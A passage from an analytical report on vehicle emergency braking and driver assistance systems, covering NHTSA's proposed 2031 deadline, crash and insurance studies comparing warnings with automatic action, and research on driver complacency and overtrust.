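The Alliance went to court in January 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the court put the case on hold the following month while the new administration reviewed the rule. The 2029 deadline stayed in force.

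### The proposal to wait until 2031

Under NHTSA's proposal of 24 November 2026, major manufacturers would have until 1 September 2031 instead of 2029, and small ones until September 2032. The 2029 date stands until NHTSA adopts a final rule, and the public has 60 days to comment once the notice appears in the Federal Register. NHTSA used the word "Extends" in the heading of its announcement, and both FenderBender, a trade magazine for repair shops, and Land Line reported the change as already made. CollisionWeek, another trade publication, correctly reported it as a proposal.

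NHTSA's main evidence is that 2025 models had trouble at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests for its consumer ratings. The announcement gives no pass rates and names no models, so it doesn't show whether most cars failed narrowly or a few failed badly. In September 2026, NHTSA published pedestrian test results for 2027 models, and 102 models met the criteria. Those tests, described in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, measure how badly the bonnet and bumper injure someone the car has already hit.

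In 2024 NHTSA cited rapid improvement as proof that the 2029 deadline was practicable. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, now says the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". Both statements could be true, because the improvement cited in 2024 was at 70 km/h with a car as the target. A car at 100 km/h has about twice as much kinetic energy as it does at 70 km/h, and detecting a pedestrian in the dark is a different problem for the sensors.

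The notice, as quoted by Land Line, gives a more practical reason. Manufacturers make engineering decisions years before a car goes on sale, and they certify their own cars as compliant. If some models cannot meet the standard by 2029, the law would prohibit their sale.

The proposal may lead to more than a delay, since NHTSA is asking for data on whether the rule is practicable, on false braking and on the dangers of unexpected braking. The proposal would also set out procedures to check that a car can detect a malfunction in its braking system and alert the driver. Carmakers asked for such a test procedure in 2024, but NHTSA refused. The change looks like an improvement for driving in poor visibility, since a warning light is a weak safeguard if nobody tests it.

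Safety groups objected on the same day. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of consumer, medical and insurance organisations, argues that manufacturers already had more than five years to comply and that 90 percent of new cars have some form of automatic braking. It also finds it odd that the government is speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking, while giving manufacturers of ordinary cars more time to meet the braking requirements. It opposes any weakening of those requirements. The National Consumers League (2026) also criticised the delay.

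Equipping a car with automatic braking is much easier than making it pass these tests, so the 90 percent figure does not rebut NHTSA's point. The group's comparison with driverless cars is a stronger argument, although those cars can carry far more expensive sensors.

NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year, at a cost of $354 million a year. At that rate, the two-year delay would mean about 720 more deaths. The real number is probably smaller, because manufacturers will improve many cars before the deadline. It could also be smaller if an earlier deadline would have led to cars that brake too readily. A separate, earlier date for the pedestrian tests at city speeds would keep some of the benefit while leaving more time to resolve the dispute about motorway speeds.

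### A failed test and the case for warning

Automatic braking performs badly in some tests of the conditions where a driver most needs it. Warnings generally depend on the same sensors, so these results do not show that a car should only warn in the dark. If the Honda's software does not recognise a pedestrian in a reflective jacket, the driver gets no warning either.

When the system detects a hazard late, the case for automatic braking over a warning is even clearer. Automatic braking that starts too late to prevent a collision can still make it much milder than a warned driver would. A tester who counts only collisions would miss that difference.

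Poor results at night are a reason to improve sensors and lower speeds. They favour a warning over braking only when the system is unsure what it has detected, because braking more readily would then lead to unnecessary braking. To find out how often that happens, testers would have to measure false activations in darkness and rain as thoroughly as they measure collisions.

Automatic braking remains almost untested in fog. No test in the US standard shows whether a car would stop for a pedestrian in those conditions. If the system's performance has dropped too far, the standard relies on the car to detect this and turn on a warning light, and on the driver to slow down.

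## Crash and insurance records of warning and braking systems

Track tests measure what a car can do on a prepared course, while crash records show what happens when millions of people drive in ordinary traffic, in any weather, sometimes with the system switched off. The two kinds of evidence broadly agree. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) matched 98 million cars against 21.2 million police crash reports from 16 US states and found that automatic braking prevented fewer crashes in models that had not met the criteria of NHTSA's consumer braking tests. The study was published by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA share data for the non-profit company MITRE to analyse.

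### How the studies work

The simplest method compares crashes per insured vehicle year for cars with a system and cars without it. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) did this for models that offered a system as an option. Comparing cars of the same model removes most differences in size and brakes, but not differences between buyers. Cautious drivers may be more willing to pay for a safety option, which would make the system look more effective than it is. People who drive 40,000 km a year may also be more willing to pay, and they would make it look less effective because they have more chances to crash.

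PARTS uses a method called quasi-induced exposure, which needs no mileage figures. It counts the crashes that a system should prevent (R) and compares them with crashes that it should not affect, usually being hit from behind (H). The second number stands in for how much the cars are on the road. With e for cars that have the system and u for cars that do not,

effectiveness = 1 − (R_e/H_e) / (R_u/H_u)

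In the PARTS data, cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had 4,168 injury crashes with people on foot, on bicycles or on scooters, and other vehicles hit them from behind 290,485 times. For cars without it, the numbers were 12,883 and 660,072. Using the rear-end crashes as a control, cars with the system had 14.3 injury crashes per 1,000 control crashes and cars without it had 19.5, a reduction of 26 percent. After PARTS adjusted for the driver, the road, the weather, the type of car and its model year, the reduction was 9 percent, so those factors accounted for about two-thirds of the raw difference.

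Model year is the hardest of these to adjust for. Newer cars crash less for many reasons, and by 2020 few new cars lacked automatic braking, so there were few to compare with those that had it. PARTS assumed that the trend from 2015 to 2019 among cars without the system continued. If the trend changed after 2019, the estimates for the newest cars are inaccurate.

PARTS estimated that automatic braking cut front-to-rear crashes by 50 percent when it used each vehicle's actual mileage, and by 48 percent when it used the usual method, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*. The similar results give some reassurance about the usual method.

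PARTS data record which systems the factory fitted to each car, but not whether the driver had them switched on. The results therefore measure the effect of having a system in the car, which is what a regulator needs to know when deciding whether to require it. They understate the system's effect when it is switched on.

Insurance claims include small bumps that nobody reports to the police, and they record what the damage cost. In a test that IIHS's *Advanced driver assistance* describes, a crash caused about $28,000 of damage to the cars, and slowing the striking car to 12 mph (19 km/h) cut that to $5,700. Crash counts don't show this difference. But a claim often contains little information about how the crash happened. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) cites work by the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses US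 insurance data, in which some systems reduced claims for injuries to other people by up to 24 percent. These claims come from many kinds of crash, so the figure is not comparable with the reductions in particular crash types below.

### Hitting the vehicle ahead

Front-to-rear crashes give the clearest comparison, because for some years carmakers sold both cars that only warned and cars that also braked. IIHS first estimated that automatic braking cut these crashes by about 40 percent. After adding another carmaker and more crash data, IIHS raised its estimate to 50 percent, compared with 27 percent for warning alone (*Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes*, 2016). For crashes with injuries, it estimated reductions of 56 percent with automatic braking and 20 percent with warning alone.

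Cicchino also studied a rarer type of system that braked without warning the driver first. It worked only at up to 19 mph (31 km/h), yet it reduced front-to-rear crashes by 43 percent and those with injuries by 45 percent. The cars that had it were different models from those that only warned, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that braking accounts for most of the crash reduction in systems that combine the two.

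PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2022) repeated the comparison with 12 million crash reports from 13 states. According to the Taipei Times (2022), warning alone prevented 16 percent of front-to-rear crashes, and warning with braking prevented 49 percent. The car news site Carscoops reported that injury crashes fell by 19 and 53 percent, respectively.

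The two studies found similar effects for braking but much less similar effects for warning, possibly because a warning's effect depends on the alarm's design and on who hears it, though the studies also covered different cars and used different methods. Out of every 100 crashes, 73 still happen with a warning in Cicchino's study and 84 in the PARTS study. Adding automatic braking lowers both figures to about 50, so it prevents roughly a third of the crashes that a warning does not.

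These results allow a rough check on the cost rule, which earlier assumed a gap of 60 percentage points between action and warning. The measured gap is 23 points in one study and 33 in the other. With the same assumed costs, these smaller gaps raise the probability of danger at which a car should brake from 3.2 percent to between 6 and 8 percent. The true threshold is probably lower, because the crash studies include hazards that the sensors never detected, while the rule applies only after a detection.

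Newer US data no longer show how much automatic braking adds to a warning, because every car with automatic braking in the 2025 studies also had a warning, and so few new models had a warning alone that PARTS did not analyse them separately. The newer studies do show that the combined system has improved. It prevented 46 percent of front-to-rear crashes in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and 52 percent in those from 2021 to 2023.

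The effect also depends on crash severity. PARTS found a 55 percent reduction in crashes with moderate or worse injuries but only a 42 percent reduction in those with serious or fatal injuries. The most severe crashes often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which these systems were not designed for. Some of the benefit comes from crashes that still happened but did less harm, and researchers cannot use police records to separate those from crashes that the system prevented.

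PARTS also estimates that automatic braking becomes about 4 percent more effective for every 1,000 pounds (450 kg) less that a car weighs. It was less effective in full-size pickups and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or truck, although the numbers for those three were small. An IIHS study of pickups of all sizes found a 43 percent reduction, according to FI Magazine's *Automatic brakes cut crashes, studies say*.

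### Darkness, rain and snow

Automatic braking prevented a smaller share of front-to-rear crashes in the dark, at dawn and dusk, in bad weather and on roads that were not dry. This fits the track tests and is the best evidence from real traffic that poor visibility makes the system less effective. It does not show that a warning, which relies on the same sensors, would do better in the dark. Crash records cannot measure how much effectiveness warnings and automatic braking each lose in the dark without a comparison group of recent cars that only warned.

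The newest study, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), found that cars with automatic braking had an unexpectedly large share of front-to-rear crashes on wintry roads, on curves and among older drivers. This can happen even if automatic braking prevents crashes in all these conditions, as long as it prevents a smaller proportion of them there than elsewhere. Suppose half of all cars have automatic braking, and it prevents half of their crashes on dry roads but only a quarter on snow. For every 100 crashes by cars without it, cars with it would have 50 on dry roads and 75 on snow. They would have 33 percent of all crashes on dry roads and 43 percent of those on snow. PARTS treats the pattern as a sign of where systems might improve, not as an estimate of their effect.

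Poor grip is the most likely explanation for the result on snow. Even if the system detects a car in time, it will brake too late if it assumes a shorter stopping distance than the tyres can achieve. The result for older drivers is harder to explain, since the car should brake equally hard for everyone. Part of the benefit may come from drivers who respond to the warning before automatic braking starts, and older drivers may respond later, but this explanation is untested in these data.

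### Reversing

To make up for the driver's blocked view, a reversing car can have a camera, parking sensors that beep near an obstacle, and automatic braking.

The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI, 2026) matched about 12 million General Motors cars from model years 2020 to 2024 with more than 700,000 police-reported crashes. Cars with a rear camera, parking sensors, a cross-traffic alert and automatic braking had 86 percent fewer reversing crashes, by far the largest effect in the study.

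The 86 percent applies to all the systems together, so it does not show how much the braking contributed. The camera probably explains little of it, because US rules have required one on new cars since 2018 and the cars in the comparison group should have had one as well. Most of the effect probably comes from some combination of the two alerts and the brake.

Automatic braking should matter in reversing because a car moving at 5 km/h can stop within about 20 cm, while a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react to a beep travels 2 m before braking. The system can therefore wait until the danger is nearly certain. A false stop at that speed is mostly an annoyance, so F, the extra cost of a false action, is close to its minimum. Under the cost rule, reversing is an almost ideal task for automatic action.

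Most reversing crashes, however, damage only property, and many of the worst happen in driveways and may never enter road-crash records. An 86 percent reduction in police-reported crashes therefore does not show that the systems prevent the same share of cases in which a car backs over a child.

### Drifting out of the lane

Lane departure warning alerts a driver who drifts across a line. Lane keeping assistance also steers the car back, and lane centring steers continuously to keep it in the middle. PARTS compared all three with cars that had none of them. The first column of figures below comes from the study's raw counts, and the second from its adjusted results, with 95 percent confidence intervals:

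| Systems in the car | Raw reduction in single-vehicle road departures | Adjusted reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 8% | 2% (−1 to 5) |
| Warning and lane keeping | 32% | 5% (3 to 8) |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | 40% | 4% (1 to 8) |

Adjustment removes nearly all of the raw difference, because the cars with the most equipment are also the newest and have different owners. The remaining difference is small compared with the correction, so a modest error in the correction could double it or eliminate it. Of steering assistance and warning alone, only steering assistance has a measurable effect, but the intervals for the two overlap, so this does not prove that steering is better.

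The effects look somewhat larger for crashes with moderate or worse injuries. For these crashes, PARTS found reductions of 9 percent with lane keeping, 11 percent with both lane keeping and lane centring, and 5 percent with warning alone, though the last figure could be due to chance. Studies of General Motors cars give higher figures. Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Field effectiveness of general motors advanced driver assistance and headlighting systems* that lane systems prevented 10 to 12 percent of lane-departure crashes, and UMTRI estimates that lane keeping reduces injury crashes by 14 percent.

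Lane systems achieve much less than automatic braking, partly because they generally need visible lane markings, which may be worn away or under snow. Most do not work at low speed. A gentle steering correction cannot bring a sliding car back under control, and a driver who is drunk or asleep may drift again a few seconds later. Drivers can also override the steering, and many have switched these systems off.

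PARTS could count only single-vehicle crashes, because when two cars collide after one drifts, police reports often do not show which one left its lane. Its control crash, being hit from behind, is a poorer measure of exposure for studying lane drift than for studying automatic braking, because it happens mainly in traffic, while cars tend to run off fast rural roads.

Warnings change how people drive. In *Road Departure Crash Warning System Field Operational Test*, LeBlanc, Sayer and colleagues (2006) lent 78 drivers cars with lane and curve-speed warnings for four weeks each. With the warnings on, drivers stayed closer to the middle of the lane, crossed its edges less often and used their turn signals much more. They may have signalled more just to avoid setting off the alarm. The trial covered 83,000 miles, which is far too few to show whether these changes prevent crashes.

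Even a small effect from lane systems would be worth having. IIHS estimates in *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) that these systems could address up to 23 percent of fatal crashes involving passenger vehicles. If they prevented a tenth of those, deaths in crashes involving passenger vehicles would fall by about 2 percent.

### Pedestrians by day and by night

Automatic braking has a smaller and less certain effect on crashes with pedestrians than on crashes with cars. PARTS estimated a 9 percent reduction in injury crashes with people outside vehicles, with a confidence interval of 3 to 14 percent. UMTRI found a 35 percent reduction in pedestrians hit by the front of General Motors cars.

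That difference is too large for chance alone to explain. UMTRI studied newer cars from one maker. PARTS included systems from 2015 onwards and counted cyclists and people on scooters, whom older systems may not have recognised. PARTS also makes a deduction for newer model years, which lowers its estimates. A buyer of a new car can probably expect more than 9 percent, but it would be rash to expect 35 percent from every make.

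Neither figure separates the effect of warning from that of braking, because cars that brake for pedestrians also warn of them. The PARTS study tested for a difference between daylight and darkness and did not detect one, but this is weak evidence that there is none. The interval of 3 to 14 percent implies a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points. If the crashes were split equally between day and night, each estimate would have a standard error of about 4 points, and the difference between them would have one of 5.6. The two effects would then have to differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable from chance, and PARTS used a stricter statistical test than this. The study would probably have missed the difference if a system prevented 14 percent of crashes by day and only 4 percent at night.

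So the track tests remain the better guide to how these systems handle pedestrians at night, especially because an average over many makes hides the large differences the tests found between models.

The 2026 study found that, among crashes with people outside vehicles, those involving 15- to 19-year-olds had an unexpectedly large share of cars with pedestrian braking. PARTS does not explain why. Teenagers may move faster or less predictably than the dummies used in tests, but the analysis covered only 7,447 crashes in all, so the pattern needs confirming.

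### Speed alerts and limiters

Speed alerts compare the car's speed with a limit taken from a map or a camera that reads road signs. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, cite an estimate that widespread use of audible alerts would cut fatal crashes by about 5 percent. In their sample of cars with an audible alert, only 14 percent had it switched on. If the estimate assumes that drivers leave the alert on, that rate of use would cut fatal crashes by about 0.7 percent.

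A limiter acts instead of warning, usually by restricting engine power at the speed limit. It would slow a driver who has silenced the alarm, unless the driver had also switched off the limiter. But Cox and colleagues examined only alerts, and the PARTS studies do not cover speed assistance, so neither source gives a comparable figure for limiters. A limiter also acts far more often than an emergency brake, and each misread sign causes a false activation. If it applies a slip road's 50 km/h limit to the motorway, the driver needs to be able to override it at once. Soft protection, such as a limiter that yields when the driver presses the accelerator hard, therefore suits this task better than hard protection.

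A speed alert or limiter tied to the posted limit does little in fog, when the safe speed may be far lower. Systems that judge a safe speed have had mixed results. LeBlanc and colleagues could not confirm from their trial data that warnings about approaching a curve too fast changed how people took curves, and drivers were divided on the warnings.

### Heavy trucks

Teoh (2021) pointed out in *Effectiveness of front crash prevention systems in reducing large truck real-world crash* that researchers know less about these systems in large trucks than in cars. The PARTS studies exclude vehicles of 10,000 pounds or more, and there are reasons not to apply their results to those vehicles.

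Trucks differ from cars mainly in braking distance. At 90 km/h, a car that brakes at 9 m/s² must start braking 1.4 seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle. A loaded truck that manages only 5 m/s² must start 2.5 seconds before. The truck's automatic brake therefore has to act at about the time a car would only sound an alarm, and on equally uncertain evidence. This makes the advantage of braking over warning smaller in a truck than in a car. Truck drivers are also professionals whose employers can train them to respond to an alarm, which should raise e_w, the chance that a warning averts the crash.

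A truck, however, does far more damage than a car in a crash, so C is higher. Even late braking slows a truck, which matters a great deal at 40 tonnes. The car results support fitting automatic brakes to trucks, but we cannot tell from them how much better those brakes would be than a warning.

### The results side by side

Each percentage is the reduction in the named type of crash, compared with cars without the system. Figures for systems that act on their own generally also include the effect of a warning.

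| Task | Warning effect | Action effect | Source and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead, all crashes | 27% | 50% | Cicchino, 2017 |
| Vehicle ahead, low-speed braking without a warning | – | 43% | Cicchino, 2017 |
| Vehicle ahead, all crashes | 16% | 49% | Taipei Times, on PARTS, 2022 |
| Vehicle ahead, 2021–2023 models | Not separated | 52% | PARTS, January 2025 |
| Vehicle ahead, serious or fatal injury | Not separated | 42% | PARTS, November 2025 |
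| Reversing | Not separated | 86%, with camera and alerts | UMTRI, 2026 |
| Leaving the road, all crashes | 2%, may be chance | 4–5% | PARTS, January 2025 |
| Leaving the road, moderate or worse injury | 5%, may be chance | 9–11% | PARTS, November 2025 |
| People outside vehicles, injury crashes | Not separated | 9% | PARTS, January 2025 |
| Pedestrians, injury crashes, GM cars | Not separated | 35% | UMTRI, 2026 |
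| Speeding, fatal crashes | About 5%, a forecast | – | Cox and colleagues, 2024 |

### What drivers switch off

An automatic action could protect drivers less than a warning if it annoys them enough that they switch it off. For example, if automatic braking prevents half of crashes while it is on and a warning prevents a fifth, the warning prevents more crashes overall once more than 60 percent of drivers have switched off automatic braking, assuming all drivers leave the warning on.

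Most drivers leave automatic emergency braking on. In 2023, Cox and colleagues checked the settings of more than 2,000 cars, from six makers, brought in for service around Washington, DC. Automatic braking was on in 93 percent of the cars where they could check it. The real share is probably higher, because they looked only at systems that keep their last setting, and many newer cars turn automatic braking back on at every start.

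Lane systems were on in 87 percent of cars, though the share ranged from 56 to 99 percent by maker. A similar study in 2016 found them on in only 51 percent. Drivers were more likely to leave the system on if it could steer as well as warn, which suggests that losing control was not their main objection. A steering correction may be less irritating than a beep, and passengers do not hear it. Drivers also left the system on more often when turning it off required a menu instead of a button, so some of the 87 percent may reflect inconvenience more than approval.

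Lane systems show weak results only partly because drivers switch them off. If a system prevents 5 percent of crashes across all the cars that have it, and only half of the drivers keep it on, it prevents about 10 percent while it is running, which is still far below the figure for automatic braking.

Seventy percent of drivers kept a visual speed alert on, five times the share that kept an audible one. The audible alert would have to be five times as effective for each driver who kept it on to provide the same overall benefit. In an earlier survey that Cox and colleagues cite, more than 60 percent of drivers said they would be open to leaving an audible alert on, so what drivers say about an alert they have never used is evidently a poor guide to whether they will keep it on.

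Annoyance is the main reason people give for switching off warnings, and frequency has a lot to do with it. A lane alarm goes off whenever a driver changes lanes without signalling, while a collision alarm is rare. In Sweden, Klingegård and Larsson asked drivers in March 2021 which of their cars' systems they used. The share who had a system but did not use it was:

| System | Drivers who did not use it |
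|---|---|
| Collision warning or braking for pedestrians and cyclists | 3% |
| Collision warning or braking for cars | 4% |
| Blind-spot detection | 5% |
| Adaptive cruise control | 10% |
| Lane departure warning | 24% |
| Lane keeping assistance | 28% |

Systems that warn and systems that act both appear at each end of this list. How often a system activates, and whether the driver agrees that something was wrong, seem to matter more than whether it warns or acts.

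The survey took place in winter, and drivers' reasons for not using the systems reflected that. Dirty sensors had stopped 45 percent of adaptive cruise control users from using the function at some point, but only 13 percent of lane-keeping users. Darkness had stopped 21 percent of lane-keeping users and 7 percent of cruise control users. Lane-keeping users who had met at least one such limitation were also more likely to switch the system off because it made driving worse. Only 23 percent of them said they never did this, compared with 48 percent of those who had met none. Drivers may therefore leave a system that often fails in snow switched off in clear weather too.

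FIA's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026) draws on almost 13,500 survey responses from across Europe about adaptive cruise control and lane keeping. It links drivers' satisfaction, trust and use to how precisely the system works, how secure it makes them feel and how much stress it relieves. This suggests that better sensors would increase use as well as improve performance.

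### Harm that leaves no record

When a car automatically brakes for a shadow and nobody hits it, neither the police nor an insurer hears about it. If the car behind does hit it, the report will show an ordinary rear-end crash in which the following driver struck the car ahead. A typical report does not record that the first car braked by itself or that the road ahead was clear.

The usual method can even make this harm look like a benefit, because it uses crashes in which the car is hit from behind as its control. Suppose automatic braking halves the crashes in which a car strikes the one ahead, but false braking means that other cars hit it from behind 10 percent more often. The formula counts those extra crashes as a sign that the car was on the road more, so it gives a reduction of 55 percent instead of 50.

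The mileage study can be used to check for this error. If false braking caused many extra crashes from behind, the usual method should give a higher estimate than one based on distance driven. The usual method gave a slightly lower estimate, 48 percent compared with 50 percent. Taken at face value, this means that cars with automatic braking were hit from behind about 4 percent less often per mile than cars without it. The estimates may not be precise enough to support that exact figure, but they give no sign that false braking causes enough rear-end crashes to cancel the benefit.

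A smaller effect could still exist, along with whiplash, frightened passengers and drivers who stop trusting the brake. Researchers would need a log of every activation and a recording of what was in front of the car to measure these. Connected cars can already supply part of this data. Researchers have used data sent from General Motors cars to measure how often drivers leave collision and lane warnings on, and the same connection could report each time a car brakes on its own.

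## Whether drivers pay less attention when a system can act

Crash reports would rarely show whether automatic braking had made drivers careless, because police seldom learn what a driver was doing just before a crash. IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) compares police reports with data from safe-driving phone apps. Drivers had been using their phones in the 30 seconds before impact in 7 percent of single-vehicle crashes and 8 percent of two-vehicle crashes, but police recorded phone use in less than 1 percent of the same crashes. These drivers had volunteered to let an app monitor them, so other drivers may use their phones more. Researchers have to film drivers, track their eyes or stage an emergency to find out whether assistance changes attention.

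Inagaki wrote in 2011 that Japan's pre-crash braking systems were designed only to reduce the damage from a collision, not to prevent the collision, because the authorities were concerned that drivers would stop watching the traffic if the car took every safety action for them. If that concern was exaggerated, some people were hurt in collisions that earlier braking would have prevented.

### How complacency arises

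Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. In the best-known experiment on it, from 1993, the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and colleagues gave volunteers three simplified cockpit tasks on a computer screen. The volunteers kept a cursor on target and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The routine sometimes missed a fault, which the volunteers were supposed to catch.

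Volunteers caught about a third of the faults the automated routine missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch had little trouble, so the others missed faults because they had other things to do and the routine seemed to be taking care of the gauges, not because people cannot monitor a machine.

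Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey developed this into a general account in 2010. Attention is limited, so people direct it where it seems necessary, and watching a reliable system seems unnecessary. Each time they skip a check and nothing goes wrong, they have a little more reason to skip the next one. Parasuraman and Manzey found the effect in experts as well as novices, and concluded that practice and instructions do not remove it.

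One objection is that missing a failure doesn't prove complacency. Moray and Inagaki pointed out in 2000 that even someone who checks at a sensible rate will miss some events. A driver who glances at a display every ten seconds will catch only about 30 percent of signals that last three seconds. Before calling that driver complacent, a researcher has to say how often a reasonable person would look.

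Drivers have little information for judging how often they should check on a system. Suppose a partial automation system meets a situation it cannot handle once every 5,000 km, and its owner uses it for 1,000 km a month. The owner will see about five months of faultless driving between failures and may reasonably conclude that the system does not fail.

### Overtrust and overreliance

Inagaki distinguishes overtrust from overreliance, which people often treat as the same mistake. Overtrust is wrongly judging a system trustworthy, and overreliance is acting on that judgement. Drivers can overtrust a system in three ways. They may overrate its performance, assuming that it will handle any event because it has handled every event so far. They may misjudge its process, never reading the manual because they believe they don't need to know how the system works. They may also misjudge its purpose,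 assuming that the car's behaviour must be appropriate even when it puzzles them.

Whether these mistakes lead to danger depends on how the driver encounters the system. Inagaki compares emergency braking with adaptive cruise control:

| | Automatic emergency braking | Adaptive cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| How often the driver sees it work | Rarely or never | Many times a day |
| What the driver gains by relying on it | Almost nothing in the few seconds it acts | A rest for the legs, or attention to spare for finding the way |
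| Time to step in if it does the wrong thing | Almost none | Usually enough |

Repeatedly seeing a system work helps the driver learn what it does, but the lessons come mostly from easy situations. A driver who has watched adaptive cruise control slow down behind hundreds of cars may expect it to slow for one cutting in from the side. Slides by Inagaki (2016) show a case in which the system gives no sign of slowing as a car seems about to cut in.

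Inagaki concludes that emergency braking should cause little overreliance. Most drivers never see it work, so they have little experience on which to base trust. Some may trust it anyway because a dealer told them that the car brakes by itself. But Inagaki doubts that anyone would risk their life by turning to another task when they could not correct the system if it failed. Inagaki and Itoh (2013) later extended the framework to include what the driver trusts and what action the driver chooses as a result.

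This argument considers only what a driver gains during the few seconds when the brake is working, but a driver can rely on the brake long before then. Someone who believes the car will stop by itself can follow more closely or read a longer text message on every trip, which spreads the benefit over hundreds of hours. Finding out whether drivers behave this way requires data.

### Adaptation to emergency systems

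Researchers use the term behavioural adaptation when people respond to a safety feature by changing how they drive in ways its designers did not intend. Anti-lock brakes are the classic case. In the 1980s, Aschenbrenner and Biehl followed a Munich taxi fleet in which some cars had anti-lock brakes and others did not. Over three years, the two groups had about the same accident rate. Observers riding as passengers, who did not know which brakes each car had, noted sharper cornering and less accurate lane keeping in the cars with anti-lock brakes. In Norway, Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo (1997) found that taxis with anti-lock brakes followed other vehicles more closely.

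These studies show that drivers can offset a safety gain by taking more risks, but anti-lock brakes differ from automatic emergency braking in ways that matter under Inagaki's framework. Drivers can feel anti-lock brakes work on any slippery road and learn how much harder they can brake. Taxi drivers also profit from arriving sooner. An ordinary driver whose automatic brake has never operated has much less to adapt to.

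The results for modern warnings are milder. In a University of Michigan trial reported in 2011, 108 drivers borrowed cars that warned of collisions ahead, lane drift and unsafe lane changes. They took on distracting tasks no more often with the warnings on than off, but spent slightly more time following other cars closely. The drivers therefore adapted somewhat, though to a system that only warned them.

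There is less direct evidence on emergency braking, and the clearest result concerns other people's cars. Kinosada, Kobayashi and Shinohara (2021), in *Trusting Other Vehicles’ Automatic Emergency Braking Decreases Self-Protective Driving*, found that drivers protected themselves less when they trusted an approaching vehicle to brake automatically. Inagaki's argument does not cover this case well, because the drivers relied on a system they did not control and had probably never seen work. If such reliance is common on real roads, it will matter more as more cars have automatic brakes and drivers come to expect them.

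Crash records limit how large the effect can be. The finding that automatic braking halves front-to-rear crashes already includes the effect of any carelessness the system causes. If the system would prevent 55 percent of crashes when drivers' behavior stayed the same, but drivers got into 11 percent more dangerous situations, the net reduction would be 50 percent. Drivers would have to get into more than twice as many dangerous situations to cancel the benefit altogether.

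Inattention would also cause crashes that automatic braking cannot prevent, such as those from drifting out of the lane. Insurance claims cover crashes of every kind. With collision warning and automatic braking, claims for damage to other vehicles were 8 percent lower for Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and 13 percent lower for BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017 (IIHS, 2024). Because claims fell overall, a large rise in other crashes is unlikely.

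A moderate rise in other claims is harder to rule out. If 30 of every 100 claims come from hitting the vehicle ahead and the system prevents half of those, total claims should fall by 15 percent. If they fall by only 8 percent, a 10 percent increase in the other 70 claims would explain the difference. The more likely explanation is that many claims are for car-park bumps at speeds where the system does little, but the claims data alone are not enough to tell which is right.

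### When silence seems to mean safety

Drivers can rely too much on a system even when it only warns them and leaves the decision to them, because they can take the absence of a warning as a sign that the way is clear. Inagaki gives the example of a roadside transmitter that alerts drivers to crossing cars hidden behind buildings. If the alarm almost always sounds when a car is coming, drivers will learn to assume that no car is coming when it is silent. The psychologist Joachim Meyer called this response to a silent alarm "reliance".

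The habit is sensible while detection is good. Suppose a car is coming on one in five visits to the junction, and the system detects 95 percent of those cars with no false alarms. When the system is silent, the chance that a car is coming is 1.2 percent. If a fault or bad weather cuts detection to 50 percent, that chance rises to 11 percent. A driver who has stopped looking then faces nine times the risk and cannot tell from the silence that anything has changed.

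In the simulator study by Abe and colleagues, drivers braked later than usual when an alarm they had learned to expect did not come. By Inagaki's criteria, this kind of warning carries a greater risk of overreliance than an emergency brake, because drivers encounter it often and relying on it saves them a look to the side each time. When the warning fails to come, they also have nothing to react to. A system that signals when it cannot detect cars would reduce the risk, because drivers could then tell whether the lack of a warning meant that no car was there.

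### Eyes on the road, but no action

Partial automation is much closer than emergency braking to the kind of system that people stop checking. It works continuously, usually without mistakes, and relieves the driver of most of the effort. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied whether drivers on a test track near Gothenburg would still step in when they had to. Most of the researchers were from Volvo.

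The critical test involved 76 people. Each supervised a Volvo XC90 for 30 minutes as it followed another car at up to 70 km/h. A safety driver in the back seat drove in place of the automation, so the system seemed highly reliable. The researchers had told the participants, some of them in classroom training, that the system could not deal with objects in the lane and that they had to intervene. Participants got reminders if they looked away for too long. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the set-up and analyses the reactions in more detail.

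After half an hour, the test car came over a crest and an obstacle, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car, became visible 206 m ahead, about 11 seconds away. The car in front soon hid it again, then swerved out of the lane when the obstacle was about 60 m and three seconds away from the test car. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it. None of them braked. About half never steered, and about a third never touched the steering wheel. Nearly all said later that they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them it would not.

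Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the automation, 21 crashed, while none of the 26 who reported low trust did. Low-trust drivers typically began steering 1.9 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.1 seconds for high-trust drivers. But the drivers rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit an obstacle has an obvious reason to say "I thought the car would stop". The ratings may therefore exaggerate how well trust predicts a crash.

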